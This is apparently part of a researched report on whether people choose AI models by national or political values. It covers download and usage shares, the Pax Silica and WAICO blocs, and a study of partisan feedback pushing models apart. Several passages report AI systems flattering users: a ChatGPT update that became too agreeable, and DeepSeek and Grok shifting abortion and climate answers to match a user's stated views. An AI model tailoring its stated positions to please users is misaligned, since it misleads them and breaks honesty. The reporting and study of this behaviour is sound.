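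Other counts cover the people who build products with AI models. Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 leading language models from this site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) analysed 851,000 models there, including image and speech models, and The Decoder reproduces its breakdown by country. A third source is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps can send requests to open and closed models from many companies. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports OpenRouter's figures for one week in October.

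| Count | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Downloads of open models of all kinds | 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| Requests through OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | 48% | 40% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only) |

The two download counts differ partly because Lambert and Brand tracked only models from known organisations in China, the United States and Europe. In Longpre and colleagues' count, 21% of downloads were of models made by individuals and international groups. The share for models without a clear country may be larger, since Hugging Face (2026) puts it at about half of all downloads on its site. However, Hugging Face also puts Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads, so the two figures probably cover different periods.

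Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers is counted once. Small models, which are cheap to run, account for about three quarters of the downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had as many downloads as all the models from six other organisations combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Qwen as a whole accounts for about four fifths of the Chinese total. American models do better among large models. In a comparison of models of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the number of downloads Lambert and Brand had set as a target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of it.

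The leading region has also changed quickly. Models from Europe, mainly two from Mistral, had more than half of the downloads in the first period that Lambert and Brand describe. Meta's Llama 3 then gave the United States more than half, and China took the lead in 2025. Among new models built by altering existing ones, Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while China's reached 70%. Programmers' values can't have gone from European to American to Chinese in two years. Lambert and Brand's simpler explanation is that people who use open models tend to take the best one, so a small lead in performance produces a large lead in downloads.

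### Reading the OpenRouter figures

Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from less than 15% to more than 54% in a year, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), published in September. By late November they had led for 30 weeks in a row. In the week to 22 November they handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

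Counting tokens gives more weight to long texts. A programmer who sends a model 75,000 words of code and documents uses about 100,000 tokens, the same number as 5,000 people who each ask a 15-word question about divorce. A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much people use models for moral or political advice.

Published totals can also mislead by leaving out some models. For the week of 5–11 October, World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠* gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, out of 172 trillion. That would give American models only 11% of the tokens, although three American developers had 40% of the requests. But the remaining 66 trillion tokens are far more than developers in other countries could plausibly account for. The American total probably covers only the models near the top of the ranking.

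These shares also change too fast for values to explain them. Requests to Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, more than doubled in one week in October.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned in World Journal that OpenRouter's ranking doesn't represent the whole market. The service attracts app makers who want to compare models and prices, so its figures probably overstate the share of cheap Chinese models. They also leave out people who use ChatGPT on their phones.

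### What switching looked like in 2025

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an economist's study of OpenRouter, tracked the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, when American models still led. Customers there adopted good new models quickly, and demand for them levelled off within a few weeks.

The effect on existing models varied from release to release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious decline. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained many users without an obvious drop for any comparable model.

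Fradkin concludes that models are differentiated both vertically, meaning everyone agrees which is better, and horizontally, meaning people prefer different ones even at the same price. Preferring a model that reflects one's own values would be an example of horizontal differentiation. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens to $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% to 72.9%), so they must have liked something other than its price or score.

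The model's moral values probably weren't the reason customers stayed. Much of the traffic came from programming tools and from apps in which people chat with invented characters. Fradkin suggests the reason was the brand, a better fit with particular coding tools, or a quality that tests don't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new, and at first Google limited how much of it customers could use. The study therefore shows that customers can stay loyal to a more expensive model, but not that values can make them loyal.

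The four apps that Fradkin examined closely all used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. This could help users who care about values, because they could use the cheapest model for spreadsheets and ask the one they trust for advice. In the game theory work on competing developers, by contrast, each user picks one model for everything. But Fradkin's data describe apps rather than people, and an app can use five models even if each of its users sticks to one.

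### Price, openness and defaults

The Dong-A Ilbo reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million tokens of input, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, a company whose app reads a billion tokens a month would pay $150 for DeepSeek, $2,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol or $4,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. If all three models did the work equally well, staying with GPT-6.1 Sol would make sense only if the other things the company liked about it, including its values, were worth an extra $1,850 a month.

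CNN reports that American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because they cost less and are easier to customise. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and openness reinforce each other, since more users produce more improvements, which attract more users. A firm can also keep its data from the developer by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which users of DeepSeek's own chatbot can't do.

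Many people probably use whatever chatbot is already on their phone. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that DeepSeek was popular in many places where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Google benefits from defaults too, because it has built Gemini into its search engine, Gmail, Maps and YouTube.

Language seems to have mattered in South Korea, where the share of working-age people who use AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% during 2025. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, a craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT, and large improvements in the models' Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75, and GPT-5 100. South Korea now has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States.

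These explanations come mostly from analysts and the companies themselves. Download logs and token counts don't record users' reasons, so some users may also have cared about values. But a user who picks a Chinese model because it is cheap is not choosing Chinese values. She may never have thought about them, and the model may not have them, since Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models were only slightly closer to Chinese respondents than American models were. Other people may also have altered the model before it reached her. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Alibaba, developers have built more than 300,000 models on Qwen. She may still get the refusals on Chinese politics that come with some of these models.

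Better evidence that people choose models by their values would come from countries where American and Chinese models are equally available, similarly priced and equally good in the local language. If the models' shares of use still differed between those countries, values would be a plausible explanation, but so would habit and national reputation.

Evidence that people leave a developer over its politics or conduct would be more direct. A fall in subscriptions after a scandal isn't enough, because a rival may have released a better model that week. Researchers would need to follow the same people for several months to see where they went and whether they came back. Demand in Fradkin's data took a few weeks to settle after a release, so a shorter study could mistake a brief reaction for a lasting one.

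### Employers, app makers and governments

Many users never choose a model. An Airbnb customer has no say in which models the company uses, and may not know that it uses any. Microsoft has banned its employees from using DeepSeek.

App makers have more freedom, but they depend on developers' willingness to supply them. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine out of ten companies in the start-up incubator Y Combinator's summer 2025 group had built their business around AI. Nearly all of these depended on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that app makers now have more alternatives, although the companies using those models may have different needs from the Y Combinator start-ups.

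In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from Claude after reports that its rival OpenAI might buy the company, though Windsurf's users hadn't rejected Claude and nobody had objected to its values. Ramzanali and Wheeler raise a similar concern about Cursor, a coding tool that lets users pick among many models. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, had signalled by May 2026 that it would probably buy Cursor, which would give it a reason to favour Grok. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that would stop developers from cutting off or slowing down customers who compete with them. Such laws would protect choice for the tools' users as well as their makers.

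Governments can block a model for everyone in their country. ClickOrlando reports that Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek because of alleged security risks. China blocks ChatGPT, so DeepSeek's 89% share there doesn't show that Chinese users would prefer a Chinese model if they could freely use an American one.

In 2024, Axios expected that Chinese AI systems would not be available in America, nor American ones in China. This was more accurate about China than about America, where companies can download Chinese open-weight models and many do. Limits on a developer's own app don't necessarily keep its models out of other companies' products.

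### Kazakhstan and the two blocs

The American and Chinese governments have also begun to recruit other countries. Pax Silica, an American initiative of 2025, is meant to secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. In July 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and which will be based in Shanghai. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes WAICO as part of a campaign to present AI as an "international public good", with open models that poorer countries can run and modify for themselves.

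Kazakhstan is the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan doesn't produce the core technology it needs for its AI plans. It wants technology from both the United States and China, and a say in the rules.

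Kazakhstan also has a lot to lose from choosing between the US and China. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that its government has signed an investment deal involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The first sum is a ceiling for a single future project and the second covers a year of investment across the whole economy, so they aren't comparable, but both are large for a country of about 21 million people. In return, Kazakhstan offers critical minerals and cheap electricity.

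The US State Department now warns that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they take a substantive part in rival initiatives. The warning may force Kazakhstan to give up one of its memberships, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told The Korea Times, and she said her country doesn't want a binary choice.

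The reasons for joining either bloc are investment, chips and influence over rules, and have little to do with whether Kazakhs' moral views are closer to those of Americans or of Chinese people. The two initiatives also don't determine which chatbot a person in Almaty uses, though they could affect that choice indirectly, for example if American chips came with conditions about which models a data centre may run. If Kazakhstan lost access to American technology, its companies could still download Chinese open-weight models, but they would have fewer chips to run them on.

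Other governments are trying to keep both options. Indonesia has joined WAICO and wants to work with both sides, and Singapore is considering joining while Anthropic sets up an office there. Japan is closely aligned with the United States, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Japan would then be multi-homing as a country, choosing a model for each job based on risk and price.

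China also pays for some of the infrastructure. The research lab AidData has found Chinese state grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya. A user in Nairobi may therefore find a Chinese model on her phone or in a public service because of decisions she had no part in.

### Models built for one country

A user who wants a model with her own country's values might look for one made there. But models from outside China and the United States have a small share of the world's downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' count for 2025, British models had 2.7%, German ones 2.4%, and French and Swiss ones 0.5% each. Public First's respondents trusted Japanese AI most, yet Japan isn't among the eight countries in The Decoder's breakdown, where the smallest share was Spain's 0.1%. Poll respondents and the programmers who download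 models are mostly different people, but the contrast suggests that trust alone doesn't bring a country's models many users.

These shares group downloads by the model's country of origin, not by where the person who downloaded it lives. A hospital in Lyon that downloads a Mistral model adds as much to the French total as a start-up in Brazil does. Mistral could be popular in France and still have a tiny share worldwide, especially as its customers can also use its models without downloading them.

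Microsoft's figures cover users by country but give separate numbers only for DeepSeek. Its 89% share in China is the clearest sign of a national model succeeding at home, but Chinese users can't freely choose the main American alternatives. South Korea is a better test, because Koreans can use American models as well as Naver's HyperClovaX. Many of them pay for ChatGPT, whose GPT-4o model beat HyperClovaX in Chae and colleagues' test on Korea. This doesn't show how many Koreans use Naver's model, but it does show that having a local model available hasn't stopped many of them from paying for an American one.

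Some national products depend on foreign technology. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform that runs on a Chinese company's open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for American chips. If someone in Riyadh chose Humain because it is Saudi, whether its answers resembled a Saudi's would depend largely on what Humain had changed in the Chinese model.

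## What users' feedback does to competing models

Competing models that give similar answers today may diverge, because developers can keep training them on what their users like. A model with mostly conservative users could become more conservative and so attract more conservatives. In September 2026, Törnberg and colleagues examined this process, which they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It occurs only if people with different politics choose different models, their feedback pushes those models apart, and users respond to the growing difference.

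Heseltine and colleagues found that Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Claude, which is evidence that people choose models along party lines. Törnberg's team trained models to test the effect of feedback, then simulated what would happen if choice and feedback kept influencing each other. The data come from Americans and concern their two parties, not national values.

User feedback can influence how commercial models are trained. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal.

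### Training two copies on partisan feedback

The team used three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained one copy of each on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed. The users were artificial, with preferences taken from OpinionQA.

1. The original model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions on which the parties differ widely.
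2. For each question, a program drew 50 artificial users from the copy's audience.
3. Each user preferred whichever of the eight answers was most popular with her party and rejected the least popular one.
4. The team trained the copy to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones.

Both copies of each model then answered 160 new questions with large gaps between the parties. Averaged over five repetitions, the two Qwen copies chose different answers on 40.9% of these questions, the Mistral copies on 12.1% and the GPT-OSS copies on 20.6%.

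Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the team didn't train pairs of copies on the same feedback for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because in all 15 runs the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

The copies differed less politically than these percentages suggest. The team measured the political gap by subtracting the share of Republicans who chose an answer from the share of Democrats who did. The figures they used to calibrate their simulation imply that the copies differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points on this measure. Many of the disagreements must have been between answers with similar party support, or have cancelled each other out.

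The team also made the feedback unusually strong. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. Heseltine and colleagues' results imply audiences closer to 60/40 than 90/10, which would make the partisan signal about a quarter as strong, because one party would outnumber the other by 20 points instead of 80. Real Democrats also disagree with one another, whereas the artificial ones all ranked answers the same way.

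### New subjects and pooled feedback

Feedback on one subject can change a model's answers on another. To test this, the team left out all the training questions on one of four subjects and then tested the copies on that subject alone. The subjects were foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration.

The Qwen copies still differed on an average of 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with a different prompt format, and kept roughly two thirds or more of their political gap. A Qwen user who rated answers about taxes could therefore help change the answers other users get about immigration. The Mistral copies showed a consistent party difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of the GPT-OSS copies' differences varied with the subject and the prompt.

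Replacing part of each copy's partisan audience with artificial users drawn from the whole OpinionQA population had the opposite effect. The team tested this with a smaller Qwen model.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they would differ by chance. The team ran each condition only once, but the fall is large and steady.

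More feedback also made the copies differ on more questions. When the number of artificial users per question rose from 10 to 50, the share of questions on which the copies differed rose from 20.6% to 32.9%, though the questions and the mix of opinions stayed the same.

### When differences grow and when they die out

The simulation has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users keep their positions, but the models can move. A user at xᵢ gives a model at zₘ the score

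Uᵢₘ = −α|xᵢ − zₘ| + ρ,

where α is her sensitivity to political fit, and ρ is a bonus that counts only if she used the same model last time. The main simulations set ρ to 0. The probability that she chooses the model is

e^Uᵢₘ / Σₖ e^Uᵢₖ,

where the sum covers all the models. Each model then learns from the people who chose it:

new zₘ = zₘ + η(fₘ − zₘ) − λzₘ.

Here fₘ is the average feedback from the model's users, which reflects their positions plus some noise. The number η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is a pull towards the centre, representing training that keeps all the models close to a shared baseline.

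A simpler version with no noise illustrates one step. Half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and the two models are at −0.1 and 0.1. As in the team's main simulations, α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

- A user at 0.4 is 0.3 from the right-hand model and 0.5 from the left-hand one, so her scores are −1.2 and −2.0. She chooses the nearer model with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.
- The right-hand model's audience is therefore 69% right-wing and 31% left-wing, with an average position of 0.69 × 0.4 − 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.152.
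- The feedback moves the model 0.05 × (0.152 − 0.1) = 0.0026 to the right, and the pull moves it 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 back. It ends up at about 0.1016.

The left-hand model moves to −0.1016, which makes the choice slightly clearer, so slightly more users will pick the nearer model. If the steps continue, the models settle at about ±0.26, where 89% of users choose the nearer model.

When α is 2, only 60% of users choose the nearer model at first. The right-hand model's audience then averages 0.079, closer to the centre than the model itself. Both the feedback and the pull move the model inward, to about 0.098, and the difference eventually disappears.

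In this two-model version, small differences grow only if 0.4α is greater than 1 + λ/η. With the values above, α has to exceed 3, or 5 if λ is 0.05 instead of 0.01. The full simulation has a different threshold, but differences there also grow when users care enough about political fit and models respond strongly enough to feedback relative to the pull towards the centre. They grow more easily when users tend to return to the model they used before.

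In the full simulation, the models' starting positions almost determined their final ones, with a correlation of 0.974. A model that happened to start slightly to the left of its rivals usually stayed to their left, though no developer had planned it. When the team shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the differences between models largely vanished.

Heseltine and colleagues' experiment can't show which side of the threshold real users are on. The 19.9-point party gap in its later, paid task implies an α of about 4 if one model seemed 0.1 closer to the user than the other, but about 2 if it seemed 0.2 closer. The smaller gap in the first task implies values of about 2 and 1 under the same two assumptions. The main simulations therefore use the top of the range. The team also didn't test whether people would notice the differences between the trained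 copies and choose accordingly. A simulation step doesn't correspond to any fixed period, so the simulation can't predict how soon models would separate.

An older theory makes separation look more likely. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied services that retrain on their own users while groups of users move towards whichever service suits them best. They proved that, apart from some fragile special cases, each group uses a single service in every stable outcome. In their model, users eventually move entirely to the best service for them and nothing pulls the services towards a common centre, so separation doesn't require a threshold.

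Users' total loss, a measure of how badly the models suit them, never rises during this process, but a small group can still end up badly served. Suppose three groups want a model at 0, 1 and 5, they make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users, and loss grows with the square of the distance between a group and its model. Total loss is lowest with two models at 0.5 and 5, but models at 0 and about 1.73 are also stable, with the groups at 1 and 5 sharing the second. The smallest group is then 3.27 away from its model and has no better one to switch to. A small country could be in the same position, though Dean and colleagues didn't study countries.

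### One model that adapts to each user

A model that gives each user answers she likes could remove much of the reason for users to sort themselves among models. Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican feedback, and included the user's party in each prompt. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19–24% of new questions, compared with 3–4% for Qwen. GPT-OSS's results depended on the prompt format. Mistral had also shown the smallest difference between separately trained copies, and Qwen the largest. Adaptation within a single model and divergence between separately trained copies may therefore be substitutes, but the team ran this test only once per model.

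Some products already adapt in this way, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found with Grok. In most of the study's 7,500 conversations, the scripted user revealed her opinion of a topic while chatting, then asked the system for its view and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table gives the average scores for the groups of users who received the least and the most liberal answers.

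| System | Developer's country | Answers refused | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

DeepSeek's answers varied most. When it answered, it expressed almost total opposition to abortion to strong conservatives and gave other users liberal answers. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than GPT's because each is based on fewer than 180 answers.

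Refusing to take sides on abortion appears to be a policy, since all six systems adapted their answers to the user when asked about pineapple on pizza. On climate change, most of them stayed close to the scientific consensus regardless of the user's views. Grok was the main exception, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

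The topic could also change a system's behaviour. On Catalan independence, the only topic specific to a country outside the United States, DeepSeek answered and adapted to most users, while Grok favoured Spanish unity whatever the user thought.

Grok used to adapt to liberals too. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, averaged 9.2 on abortion with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. The change since then is what one would expect if Grok were learning from a mostly conservative audience, but xAI could also have made it deliberately, and the audit's results can't distinguish between the two.

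A model can keep adapting to a user from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's opinions on four subjects through its memory or custom instructions, then asked eight other questions in new conversations. Answers for the user with Republican opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while those for the user with Democratic opinions mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The study used only three accounts, so some of the differences may be random.

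The April 2025 ChatGPT update also shows that feedback doesn't have to move a model towards one party. The update made the model too agreeable in general, and OpenAI thinks the new rating signal may have contributed.

If models adapted to their users, people would have less reason to sort themselves into different models. But both could happen, if conservatives first choose Grok and then get answers tailored to conservatives. The theorem on personalised models treats separate offers to each user as good for users, but it assumes that users gain nothing from being told they are right.

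### Audiences divided by country

The training experiment and the simulation concern two American parties on a single left–right scale, so applying their results to national audiences is inference. A similar spiral might occur between countries even if people didn't choose models by values. China blocks ChatGPT, so most Chinese users' feedback goes to Chinese developers, whatever those users think of American models. In the two-model example, if each model had only users from its own side, the models would settle at ±0.33, further apart than when users choose for themselves. Restrictions on access could therefore make models differ by national values even where free choice would not.

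There is little evidence of this so far. Haslett and colleagues tested models from as late as mid-2025, more than two years after China blocked ChatGPT, and found that Chinese models still answered moral questions much like American ones. Developers may make little use of feedback on such questions, or shared English text and distillation may keep the models similar, as the pull to the centre does in the simulation. Developers may also get little feedback from companies that run open-weight models themselves.

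Research on how models adapt to individual users is starting to cover countries other than the United States. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test of whether contested terms, loaded premises and details about the user shift a model's answers in several national contexts. It doesn't address what happens when whole countries train different models.

### Whether separate models are desirable

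Hall argues that a choice of models would lower the stakes of any one company's values. His argument is about power, and it holds even if the models don't give better answers. It is most persuasive for questions such as the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports Hall's view that people may agree on the facts of that issue but disagree about which values matter most.

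The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, shares Hall's worry about echo chambers and argues that politically diverse AI systems could deepen polarisation. It wants systems to be accurate and to stay neutral between lawful moral views. But Hall points out that neutrality could itself favour the status quo.

In a later post, *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall says he prefers chatbots that offer users an open menu of perspectives to ones that guess users' politics and adapt without telling them. His prototype gives a neutral answer first and then lets the user ask for, say, a libertarian one. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, admits that people might rarely use such a menu. It would also let them choose between values without choosing between developers, since a single model can supply every perspective. The developer would still decide what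 to put on the menu, unless it let political groups write their own entries.

Pooling feedback would keep competing models from diverging, but a company can pool only the feedback it has. If Democrats use one company's model and Republicans another's, the companies would have to cooperate, for example by sharing reference data or using common tests. Törnberg and colleagues doubt that companies would keep cooperating voluntarily, because they want to protect their data and please their existing users.

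The team also asks whose preferences a pooled baseline would serve. Their simulation has equally large groups on the left and right, so the average is close to 0 and looks neutral. If 95% of users were at 0.4 and 5% at −0.4, the average would be 0.36, which is 0.04 from the majority and 0.76 from the minority. A worldwide pool would likewise give most weight to the countries whose people send the most feedback. Somebody would have to decide whether to correct for that, which brings back the problem of choosing one set of values for everyone. The team wants such decisions to be open to the public, with independent oversight and ways to contest them.
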